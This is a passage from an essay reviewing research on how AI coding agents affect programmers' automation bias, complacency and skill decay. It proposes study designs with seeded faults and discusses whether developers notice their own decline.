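The kind of help the AI gives seems to explain much of the disagreement. The best evidence comes from an experiment in high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Yao summarises. Access to ordinary ChatGPT raised students' grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. An AI tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades but didn't lower exam grades. The researchers decided which kind of help each student got, so curiosity or ability can't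 easily explain the difference, as they could for Shen and Tamkin's six patterns.

Restricting the AI does not always help. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) compared unrestricted AI with an AI coach that limited its hints in a programming course, and both groups made similar gains on a test of concepts. The comparison may understate the coach's effect, because a few students with the coach looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI when they got stuck.

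The results also depend on what the test measures. Contractor and Reyes mostly tested knowledge of a topic, and reading a clear explanation prepares people well for that. It prepares them less well for debugging, which they have to practise by finding faults. The beginners with Codex still practised changing code by hand, and the students in the interview course had to understand their programs well enough to discuss them.

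The studies also differed in what people did with the time AI saved. Contractor and Reyes rewarded correct answers with lottery tickets, and students with AI spent about as long on the task as students without it. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to hurry. In Bergh and Vassar's study, students with ChatGPT finished in about two thirds of the time. People may learn better with AI if they spend the saved time on understanding than if they stop sooner. None of these experiments varied the kind of help, the practice and the time separately, so they can't show which matters most.

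### Why these results do not show skill decay

Most of these studies measured how well people learned something new. Shen and Tamkin's participants had never used Trio, so they could not have lost any skill with it. Those who coded without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but even for experienced programmers the quiz measured only what they had learned about Trio in the previous half hour, and nobody tested whether their Python had got worse.

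The puzzle experiment did include a test beforehand, and most participants improved. People who improve less than a comparison group have learned less, but their skills have not declined.

Existing skill may help people learn from AI. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which some patent lawyers used AI for drafting. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Senior lawyers may know enough to question a draft and learn from the answer. It is unknown whether the same is true of senior programmers.

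Even experienced programmers can fail to acquire skills, because they always have new things to learn. An engineer who delegates all the work with each new library to an AI could keep every old skill and still, within a few years, understand very little of the code they are responsible for.

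## Telling the three apart in one study

Suppose Ruth, Tomas, Ines and Samir work for the same company, and each has let an invoice query through without its ownership check. Their manager sees four bugs, but can't tell from the count that Ruth believed a wrong summary, Tomas never opened the file, Ines forgot something she used to know, and Samir never learned it. The count would also go up if agents helped the team release more code with the same share of faults.

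### What workplace figures leave open

Other common metrics have the same problem. A rising acceptance rate can mean that programmers have become less critical or that the agent has improved. Review time can stay the same while reviewers change what they look at. Yang and colleagues note that the AI's reviews saved no time in the experiment where developers stayed near the lines GPT-4 had marked. A manager who tracked only review time would have seen no change.

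Lines of code measure output, which can rise while ability falls. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on mathematical word problems in supervised tests but appeared to do better in unsupervised ones. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better at a game with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). Weaker players may have relied on the AI more, but whatever the reason, assisted scores were a poor measure of players' own ability.

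Combining several figures doesn't necessarily help tell the three apart. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. From the earlier to the later half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, yet the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

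The researchers consider three explanations: reviewers learned to trust agents that deserved it, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or approving became a habit and they stopped inspecting the code. They favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better agents would also give reviewers less to comment on. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, which counts against the idea that reviewers became more lenient in general. But we would also expect that fall if the agents had improved and the people hadn't.

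The best evidence against that explanation is that approvals rose with the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed, but hardly at all with the date. For any one reviewer, though, the two increase together and are hard to separate. Skill decay would also fit the figures, since reviewers who could no longer spot faults would approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, so they couldn't rule out any of these explanations.

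A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), analysed the wording of the same reviewers' comments and found no steady decline in how varied, technical or actionable they were. The reviewers could still have become worse at finding faults, because someone who finds half as many can still describe each one carefully.

### A design that could separate them

To tell the three apart, researchers need to know where the faults are and control when people have the AI. They could recruit experienced programmers who are about to adopt an agent and randomly assign some to keep coding by hand for a year. At the start, everyone would review a batch of code changes without the AI. Some would contain seeded faults, such as a missing ownership check, and the rest would be clean.

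The agent group then reviews similar batches with an AI that overlooks the seeded faults or wrongly explains them away. Some faults come early in a session and others after a long run of correct output. The editor logs which files, tests and warnings each reviewer opens. A year later, the researchers repeat the tests. They also rotate the batches between conditions so that a harder set of faults doesn't skew the comparison.

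The closest existing experiment is by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose and repair faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. Everyone first worked manually for 40 minutes. Three groups then had an automated aid for three more 40-minute blocks, while a fourth continued without one. At the end, everyone worked manually again. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis late in the last block in which it was available. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed it, while only one of the 14 without an aid got that fault wrong.

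In a second experiment by the same team, with 88 students, those who had already seen the aid fail once followed a later wrong diagnosis 4.5% of the time, compared with 20.4% for those who hadn't. This is a problem for the design because a seeded fault early in a session could make reviewers more careful for the rest of it. To avoid this, the researchers should randomly give half the agent group its seeded faults early and the other half late.

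### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They show how many of 100 seeded faults each group finds, with the faults spread across many reviewers.

| Test | Agent group | Hand-coding group |
|---|---|---|
| At adoption, unaided | 80 | 80 |
| At adoption, with AI, early in a session | 65 | not tested |
| At adoption, with AI, after a long run of correct output | 50 | not tested |
| A year later, unaided | 70 | 78 |

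The differences give a provisional estimate of each effect:

*automation bias = 80 − 65 = 15 points*

*complacency = 65 − 50 = 15 points*

*skill decay = (80 − 70) − (80 − 78) = 8 points*

The last line subtracts the hand-coders' two-point drop because something other than the agent must have caused it, such as a harder final batch. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that any change in the comparison group is part of the estimate. If the agent group had stayed at 80 while the hand-coders improved to 88, the subtraction would also give eight points, but the difference would reflect a failure to acquire skill, not skill decay.

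The estimates are also imprecise. If each test consists of 100 independent opportunities to catch a fault, the 95% confidence interval for skill decay runs from about −8 to 24 points. The study would need roughly 860 opportunities per test in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point effect.

### What else could explain the drops

Fatigue might explain some or all of the drop from 65 to 50. Agarwal and colleagues quote one practitioner who felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after twice as long writing code. The researchers could check this by having some people review the same changes for the same length of time without the AI's comments. If that group's figure fell from 80 to 74 over the session, fatigue would account for about six of the 15 points.

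A long run of correct output may not matter much. Among students in the second spacecraft experiment who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what we would expect from complacency. But 20 correct diagnoses in an afternoon may be very different from months of good work from an agent.

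The drop from 80 to 65 counts as automation bias only if reviewers opened the evidence that would have exposed the fault. Suppose unaided reviewers miss 20 faults, including four where they didn't open the relevant file. With the AI they miss 35, including 12 where they didn't open it. Eight of the 15 extra misses come from not looking, which is closer to complacency. In the other seven, reviewers opened the file and still missed the fault, so only those can count as automation bias.

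Even opening the file doesn't prove that someone took in what it contained. In the first spacecraft experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it. *Misuse of automation*, a shorter paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, also describes the second experiment, in which they stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six hadn't checked everything, four had looked at the right readings but couldn't report them correctly, and only one knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. A study of code review should ask similar questions, because those last five students would look the same in a log.

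The three effects may not be additive either, because someone who never opens a file can't miss its fault a second time through lack of skill. If decay makes reviewers miss a tenth of the faults they would otherwise find, then after a year, reviewers with the AI will find 45 faults late in a session. Subtracting the full 15, 15 and 8 would give 42. Testing the agent group with the AI again after a year would measure the actual number.

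Bias and complacency may also overlap, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* traces both to attention, but they don't always change together. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience an alarm system's misses during training. Those participants later made fewer errors of omission but no fewer errors of commission. The seeded faults should therefore include some that the AI fails to mention and some that it wrongly explains away.

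The eight points of apparent decay could partly reflect a change in how readily reviewers flag code, so the batches need clean changes as well as faulty ones. Suppose that at adoption reviewers flag 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones, and that a year later they flag 70% and 5%. A standard measure of how well people tell two things apart, d′, converts both rates to standard-deviation units and subtracts the second from the first. Here d′ is 2.12 at adoption and 2.17 a year later, so these reviewers can still recognise a fault as well as before but have become more reluctant to flag one. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues raise the same concern about a study of diagnostic learning that measured only accuracy.

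### Why the unaided test needs a delay

If programmers took an unaided test on the day they stopped using the agent, researchers couldn't separate skill decay from the kind of carry-over that Liu and colleagues may have found after only minutes of AI use.

Carry-over can also be helpful. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), some of the benefit of having AI persisted in a follow-up exercise without it. The researchers called this "carry over" rather than learning because they tested people immediately and didn't give them a new task.

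Trattner suggests waiting, say, 7 to 14 days, with longer follow-ups for professional use. Deciding what programmers should do in the meantime is harder. If they keep using the agent at work, their habits have no chance to fade, but if they code by hand, they may relearn what they had lost. Ideally they would do work that involves neither coding nor AI, but few employers would agree to that.

Testing on the first day and again two weeks later would help. If the agent group scored 70 and then 76, while the hand-coders stayed at 78, the estimate of decay would shrink from eight points to two. The six points that disappeared might have been carry-over, or skill that came back quickly with a little practice. The remaining two points would be better evidence of lasting loss.

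### Recent proposals for measuring what remains

Trattner's protocol distinguishes two quantities. The "epistemic transfer effect" is the difference in later unaided performance between people who practised with AI and people who did something else. "Tool-removal cost" is the difference between people's current performance with and without the tool. It doesn't measure lost skill. A programmer who finds 90 faults with a good AI reviewer and 80 without it has a tool-removal cost of ten faults, even if 80 is the most they have ever found unaided.

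The result also depends on which group the AI users are compared with. In a hypothetical example from Trattner, people later judge 70% of claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after no extra practice. The AI group has learned something, but no more than it would have learned by practising without AI.

Task order can easily confound a removal test. In Trattner's study of health claims, people who had practised with one version of an AI scored 88.6% with it and 69.2% without it. But everyone judged the first four claims with the AI and the last four without it, so fatigue or carry-over could account for some of the gap.

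*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) presents a model that predicts people's unaided judgement months later from the checks they made during practice. It assumes that people learn the same amount from a genuine check whether the task required it or they made it because they doubted the AI. If that held for code review, the log of what reviewers checked could help predict whose skill would fade. So far Trattner has only simulated the model. It also assumes that people receive a correct explanation after every judgement, but programmers who approve a faulty query may not hear about it for months, if ever.

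In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that AI companies can analyse millions of conversations, but those records show people using the skills they have (the "stock"), not whether they are gaining new ones ("formation"). To close this "stock–formation gap", Fan proposes linking students' usage records, with their consent, to unaided tests before and after a period of AI use, including delayed tests and new problems. Another part of the study would randomly vary whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Fan expects the effects to be small enough that detecting them would require thousands of participants.

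Fan's pilot analysis of 181 university students shows why the tests need careful design. Students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and how much they counted, so the gap couldn't be attributed to AI.

Fan's proposal and Trattner's protocol would both measure ability after assistance better than most existing studies do. But neither is designed to explain why a programmer missed a particular fault while the AI was on. Explaining that still requires seeded faults and a log.

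### What existing studies have and lack

| Study | Unaided test beforehand | Wrong AI output planted | Group without AI | Delayed unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, spacecraft simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trattner, health claims | Yes | No | Yes | About 8 days |
| Wu and colleagues, logic puzzles | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Polish colonoscopy study | Yes | No | No | No |
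| Yu and colleagues, pull requests | No | No | No | No |

The spacecraft experiment has most of what such a study needs, including a log, but it lasted only hours, and its participants were students who had just learned the task. When they returned to manual work, they diagnosed faults about as accurately as before. The group whose aid had also carried out the repairs did slightly worse at keeping the system stable, while the other two aided groups improved. Manzey and colleagues saw this as a sign of skill loss, but a few hours is very little time for skills to fade from disuse. If the group had just not improved with practice, that would explain much of the difference.

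Studies of programmers each have some of the parts needed to tell the three apart. Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults but didn't follow participants for a year. Bergh and Vassar had a group without AI and a delayed test, but the test didn't measure how well students find faults. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* followed professionals for six months, with 95 completing both questionnaires, but didn't test their skills. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues were still calling for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' automation bias, fatigue and skill.

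The comparison group may be the hardest part to supply. Most professional developers already use agents, and those willing to give them up for a year are probably unusual. A more practical study might have each programmer keep doing one randomly assigned kind of work by hand, such as database queries, and leave the rest to the agent. The researchers could then compare how each person's skills changed in the work done by hand and in the work left to the agent. This would probably understate the decay, because writing queries by hand may help maintain other skills too.

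## Whether programmers can notice their own decline

Ines has little reason to suspect that she has lost any skill. She reviews queries every workday, and her reviews nearly always turn out well because the agent gets most of the queries right. Only a test without the agent would show how much of that success is hers.

Macnamara and colleagues make this argument about experts in general. People who give up a task altogether know that they are out of practice. But a surgeon with an AI assistant still operates, and the operations still go well, so the surgeon may conclude that their skills have not declined, without considering how they would handle difficult anatomy alone. The assistant may also make the work feel easier, which would make skill harder to judge.

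Messeri and Crockett describe an "illusion of understanding," in which people believe they understand something more deeply than they do. The paper applies this idea to learners. For example, Samir can follow his agent's explanation of a query and may conclude that he could have written the query himself.

The paper is purely theoretical, though its argument is plausible and programmers who use agents seem to fit its description well. It says only that experts "may be unaware" of their decay. Its full title is a question ending "without performers' awareness?", and it lists awareness among the things researchers should study.

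### From hypothesis to supposed finding

Some later writing treats the question as settled. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, reviews 67 sources on AI in software development and relies heavily on this article when discussing skills. Farrag attributes it to "Joyner et al.", but the first author is Macnamara and none of the nine authors is named Joyner. The reference also gives the wrong article number (49 instead of 46) and omits the part of the title about awareness.

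These slips matter mainly because they make the original harder to find and check. The larger problem is that the review relies too heavily on the article. Farrag writes of a "finding" that skill decay "may be imperceptible to its subjects", and presents it as part of the evidence that the problem is "not merely speculative". Later in the same discussion, Farrag drops the "may" and writes that the erosion "is gradual and imperceptible to its subjects". The review also cites the article, together with Anthropic's study of people learning Trio, for the claim that novice developers show "measurable skill atrophy". The article contains no measurements, and Anthropic's study measured new learning, not lost skill.

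Farrag recommends that developers regularly practise without AI. That may well be good advice, but Farrag's article can't show that developers fail to notice when they need such practice.

### Why overconfidence is a different problem

Much of the evidence that seems to support the hypothesis concerns other mistakes. A programmer might overrate their own work, misjudge how much the AI adds to it, or fail to notice that their ability has changed. Each mistake needs its own measure:

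*overestimate = average guess − average score*

*error about the AI = felt gain from the AI − measured gain from the AI*

*error about change = felt change in unaided ability − measured change in unaided ability*

A result of zero means that people judged correctly on average. The overestimate measures calibration, whereas Macnamara and colleagues' hypothesis is about errors in judging change.

Suppose Ines takes two unaided tests a year apart and finds 80 of 100 seeded faults in the first and 70 in the second. After each test she guesses how many she found. The table gives three invented versions of her guesses.

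| Ines's guesses | First guess (score 80) | Second guess (score 70) | Average overestimate | Felt change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten too high | 90 | 80 | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| The same both times | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Alarmed by the second test | 80 | 60 | −5 | −20 | −10 |

In the top row, Ines is overconfident on both occasions but judges the size of her decline exactly. In the middle row, her guesses are right on average, but she misses the decline completely. A study that measured only overconfidence would flag the Ines in the top row and overlook the one in the middle row, who hasn't noticed her decline. In the bottom row, she notices a real loss but thinks it is twice as large as it is. Developers who say that their skills are collapsing may also be overestimating a real loss.

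Averages can also hide errors in programmers' estimates of their own decline. Suppose ten programmers each think they have lost five points, but five of them have lost ten and the rest have lost none. The average error is zero, even though all ten are wrong. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the people who think they have lost the most actually have. That isn't enough by itself, because perceived and real losses would correlate perfectly even if everyone noticed exactly half of their loss.

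### How much people overrate their work

People who work with AI often overrate the result. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, for example, people with an assistant rated their answers as more secure than people without one did. The relevant question is whether AI makes people more overconfident than they already were.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, none of which involved programming. In the second of its two studies, 245 people had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every problem, and 207 people worked alone. Everyone then guessed how many problems they had solved, knowing that an accurate guess would earn them extra money.

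| Group | Average score (out of 20) | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without ChatGPT | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |
| Difference between groups | 3.60 | 3.51 | −0.09 |

Both groups thought they had solved nearly four more problems than they had, so in this study ChatGPT raised people's scores without making them more overconfident. In the first study, the researchers' statistical model indicated more bias among ChatGPT users, but the unaided group used for comparison came from another team's earlier research. The second study's comparison is better because the researchers recruited both groups for the same task and offered them the same reward.

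The bottom row of the table is a real example of the pattern in the top row of Ines's table. Both groups were badly calibrated, but the gap between their guesses was almost exactly the gap between their scores. Someone who is always overconfident by the same amount could therefore detect a decline from the drop in their own guesses. The results don't show that people do this, because they compare different people on one occasion.

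In the first study, the 246 participants solved 12.98 problems on average but guessed they had solved 16.50. They also overestimated ChatGPT, guessing that it would have solved 17.74 alone, when it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. About 59% described relying heavily on its answers, so overrating ChatGPT may partly explain why they overrated themselves. It can't be the whole explanation, because people without ChatGPT overrated themselves just as much in the second study.

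Participants were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. A reviewer with the same problem might accept that they miss some faults but have little idea which changes to reread.

People who reported more technical understanding of AI overrated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). We shouldn't assume that programmers avoid this mistake, but the finding is limited evidence about them because the correlation was weak and the participants were members of the public solving logic puzzles.

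Overconfidence could hide a decline if it grew as skill fell. In both groups of the second study, the lowest-scoring quarter overrated themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter did. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with less ability at a task are also worse at judging how well they do it. If Ines's overestimate grew from 10 to 14 points as her score fell from 80 to 70, her guesses would drop from 90 to 84, and she would notice only six points of the ten-point loss.

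But some researchers consider the Dunning–Kruger effect a statistical artefact, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence for it also comes from comparing weak performers with strong ones. Someone who used to be good at a task may still know what good work looks like, and so may judge their own work more accurately than someone who was never good at the task.

### How well people judge what the AI adds

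People seem to judge the AI's contribution less accurately, at least when they have to imagine working without it. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants thought ChatGPT had helped them solve about 4.9 more problems, but their scores were only about 3.5 higher than those of the unaided people in the earlier research.

The best-known example among programmers is a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in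 agent, and the Claude models of the time.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so even at its lower end the developers were wrong to think AI had saved them time.

The evidence against the developers' impression came from their own records of how long they had worked on each task. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so nobody could see directly how much time AI had saved or added. The researchers could see the slowdown only by comparing many randomly assigned tasks and adjusting for their difficulty.

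The trial is good evidence that experienced programmers can badly misjudge a tool's effect on their speed. It doesn't show that they misjudge their own skill, let alone that they miss a decline in it. AI could have slowed them down because they spent time writing prompts or checking its code, without any change in their ability. The trial didn't compare their unaided ability at two points in time.

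The slowdown is also an outdated guide to AI's current effect. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

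METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long each task took.

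One developer in the second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Such reluctance does not prove that anyone has lost a skill, since people can dislike working unaided and still be able to do it. But if the programmers who depend most on AI avoid unaided tests, studies of skill decay will miss the people most likely to have declined, and researchers may wrongly conclude that programmers judge themselves well.

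### Whether people notice that they have learned less

The evidence on learning bears a little more directly on the hypothesis, because it compares what people think they have gained with what they can do alone. In the Trio experiment, Shen and Tamkin asked participants to rate how much they had learned on a seven-point scale. People who had used AI gave lower ratings than people who had coded by hand, and they also scored lower on the quiz, so the ratings correctly reflected which group had learned less.

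One of the AI users felt they had become "lazy" and had read the introduction to the library less closely than they otherwise would have. Another thought they had a good overview but "a lot of gaps" in their understanding. Several wished they had spent more time on the AI's explanations or the details of the code.

This counts against the idea that AI always leaves people with an inflated sense of what they have learned. However, participants gave their ratings after the quiz, which had just shown them what they didn't know. One AI user was surprised to have gained no deeper understanding of a basic Trio function, which suggests that they had not noticed the gap while coding. The analysis was also exploratory, and a seven-point rating can't show whether people underestimated their gaps.

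However, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students with unrestricted ChatGPT in the mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues did not recognise their later drop in performance. It also cites research showing that learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support they won't have in the test.

The two results may differ because Shen and Tamkin asked their question straight after a difficult quiz, or because working programmers know better than school students what it takes to understand something. Both results are about how much people learned. A programmer who feels they have learned little about Trio is comparing what they know now with knowing nothing about it an hour ago. To notice skill decay, Ines would have to compare what she can do today with what she could do several years ago, which she may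 not remember accurately.

### Developers who say their skills are slipping

Many programmers report skill decay, which suggests that they can sometimes notice it. In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge of working with AI, and 73.7% named over-dependence on the tools. One respondent described team members losing hands-on problem-solving ability as they relied more on AI.

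The same percentage of respondents, 64.2%, reported significant learning benefits from AI, and another 32.1% reported some. If the same people answered both questions, at least 28% must have both reported significant learning benefits and named skill degradation. Those answers needn't conflict, since someone can learn a new framework with AI's help while getting worse at debugging. Respondents may also have benefited themselves but named degradation that they saw in colleagues or feared for the profession. According to the paper, the responses "do not establish measurable changes in developer ability".

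Forum posts are ambiguous in the same way, but more so. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News and found enough talk of declining ability to give "skill atrophy" its own category. One person wrote that many in the field were letting AI do their job and "slowly let their brains rot away". Another asked how anyone would become an experienced engineer if AI did all the work that used to give people that experience. Both comments are about other people. The researchers also found the discussions by searching for "AI slop", a term for low-quality AI output, so the posts probably came disproportionately from people already unhappy with AI.

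Personal accounts are more useful because the writer at least claims to have noticed something in themselves. *Stack Underflow* (Malouf, 2026), an essay by a software engineer with more than ten years of coding experience, describes taking a coding test partly for fun and partly to see whether the ability was still there. Malouf could have explained or even taught the solution, but got stuck almost immediately when trying to write it. It felt "like coding on a typewriter", and Malouf gave up.

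The essay supports half of the unawareness hypothesis. Malouf built and maintained complex software every day at work without noticing the loss, but it became obvious within minutes of trying to work alone. On this account, Malouf could have noticed earlier but had no occasion to.

The essay has obvious weaknesses as a measurement. It has no earlier score on a similar test, and Malouf may remember having been better than was true. Live coding tests also reward practice that engineers tend to do before job interviews and drop afterwards, with or without AI. Giving up quickly might reflect the impatience that Liu and colleagues suspected in people who had just lost access to AI, rather than a lost skill. Essays are also a biased sample, since an engineer who does as well as ever on a coding test has much less to write about.

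### Noticing a change in habits

Programmers seem more confident about how their work has changed than about how their abilities have changed. In the survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues, 61.3% of respondents said their reliance on AI tools had increased since they first adopted them, and 14.5% said it had decreased. The researchers could compare such impressions with their editor logs, but not with a test of skill.

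*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of programming with and without AI, found that people report doing less decomposition (breaking a problem into smaller parts). According to the paper, nobody knows whether decomposition is still an important skill for directing an AI, and it is unclear what engineers now learn from their work beyond how to work with the AI more effectively. Someone who knows that they decompose fewer problems has good reason to suspect that they are getting worse at it, but noticing that they practice less is different from noticing that their skill has declined.

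Some programmers also notice changes in how carefully they check. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe questioned professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. In the second round, one engineer said that six months earlier they had used the tools "a lot more cautiously" and done more fact-checking. Another reported now spending more time checking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. The first engineer may have become complacent, or may have learned where the tools were reliable.

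The same study shows that programmers could decline and still feel that they were doing well overall. In each questionnaire, 84% of the engineers said AI had made them more productive. Of the 95 who answered both, 77% gave the same productivity rating each time, and none moved to a negative one. Meanwhile, the share who said AI had worsened at least one aspect of their working experience, such as concentration or mental effort, rose from 14% to 27%.

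These answers fit the premise that work with AI continues to feel successful. They don't show that the engineers overlooked a decline, because their skills may not have declined. The questionnaires also asked about perceived effects on skill development, but the paper doesn't report those answers. Even if it did, a measure of the engineers' actual skills would still be needed to tell whether they had missed a decline.

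### When working alone reveals the loss

Malouf's experience suggests that programmers can easily check their skills by switching off the AI and trying to work without it. How much this reveals probably depends on the skill. Someone who has forgotten how to build a data structure in Java will find out when they can't start or their code doesn't compile. But Ines could review 20 queries without AI, overlook every missing ownership check, and still think the review had gone well, because nothing happens when a reviewer misses a fault. She would find out only if someone showed her what she had missed.

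This may bias what developers report. Malouf felt still able to design software but much less able to write it. The pilots in Casner's study showed nearly the opposite pattern, with their manual skills mostly intact and their thinking skills more diminished. Programming may differ from flying in this respect. But people may also notice lost syntax first because a computer rejects bad syntax at once, while a weaker design or a careless review may cause no visible problems for months. If so, developers' accounts would be a poor guide to which skills are fading, even when developers are right that some are.

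None of the studies described here compared programmers' perceived decline with their measured decline. A study of skill decay could add this comparison with very little extra work. Before each unaided test, researchers could ask programmers how many of the seeded faults they expect to find. Before the later test, they could also ask how programmers think their unaided ability has changed since the first. They could repeat both questions after the later test, before revealing any results.

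Asking Ines both before and after the second test would separate two kinds of unawareness. If she feels no change beforehand but says afterwards that the work was harder than it used to be, she only lacked an occasion to notice, and a regular afternoon without the agent might be enough to keep her informed. If she still feels no change after finding ten fewer faults, she needs someone to score her work.

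A study like this could easily make people look less perceptive than they are. With 100 faults in each test, chance alone would typically shift one person's measured change by about six points in either direction. Even if Ines knew her true loss exactly, her answer would differ from the measured loss by more than six points about a third of the time. Researchers would need to test each person several times, or test many people, before they could attribute the mismatch to poor self-assessment.

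## How the three feed one another, and when lost skill matters

A loss of skill can change how much checking is worth a reviewer's time. In the earlier example, 5% of changes are faulty, a missed fault takes 180 minutes to repair, and reading a change takes four minutes. When Ines caught 60% of faults, each reading saved 5.4 minutes of repairs on average. If she now catches only 40%, each reading saves 0.05 × 180 × 0.4 = 3.6 minutes, which is less than the reading takes. She would then save time by approving changes unread, as Tomas does, and this would not be complacency by the standard for worthwhile checks.

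The team still loses time if Ines stops reading the changes. Over 100 changes, she used to spend 400 minutes reading and miss two faults that took 360 minutes to repair, for a total of 760 minutes. If she reads nothing, all five faults get through and take 900 minutes to repair, which is 140 minutes more.

She also stops practising, so her skill will probably slip further. Researchers worry about this loop, in which a programmer who checks less gets less practice, becomes worse at spotting faults, and then relies more on the AI.

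Ines can go through this loop without knowing that her skill has slipped. She used to find three faults in every 100 changes and now finds two, so she may conclude that the agent has improved. Automation bias can also contribute, because a reviewer who no longer understands what an ownership warning means has little basis for questioning the agent's confident summary.

The loop can also continue after its original cause is gone. Suppose the agent's fault rate falls to 2%, and Ines sensibly stops reading its code for a year. Then the team moves to an unfamiliar system and the fault rate returns to 5%. Reading the code would be worth her time again if she still had her old skill, but she has lost too much of it for that to be true.

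The formula leaves out the value of practice. A reading that loses 0.4 minutes today might still be worth doing if it slows the decline in skill, but nobody seems to have measured how much practice a reading provides.

### Which parts of the loop researchers have observed

None of the studies described here followed the whole loop in the same programmers. The evidence for its separate links is uneven.

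| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Reliable output leads people to check less | Observed in flight simulations. The evidence from code reviewers on GitHub is ambiguous. |
| Less checking means less practice | Argued. Nobody practises on a change they skip, but reading changes may do little to maintain skill anyway. |
| Less practice weakens the ability to find faults | Observed for other skills, but not measured in experienced programmers. |
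| Weaker reviewers rely more on the AI | Mostly argued, with some support from surveys and correlations. |

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) offers suggestive evidence for the last link. Over three survey waves, people's confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0% to 72.7%, while the figure for using AI in "regular works" rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. The paper treats the drop in confidence as skill erosion, but people may simply have become more realistic. Even if their skills did decline, the survey can't show whether the decline led them to use AI more or using AI more caused the decline.

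### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this worry about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits, long before AI coding tools existed. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People then have to handle the rare, hard cases without the everyday practice that would prepare them.

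An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new target level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring the automation, the experienced operator may be a beginner again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A programmer whose agent fails to fix a bug may have to debug for the first time in months, in code they have never worked on.

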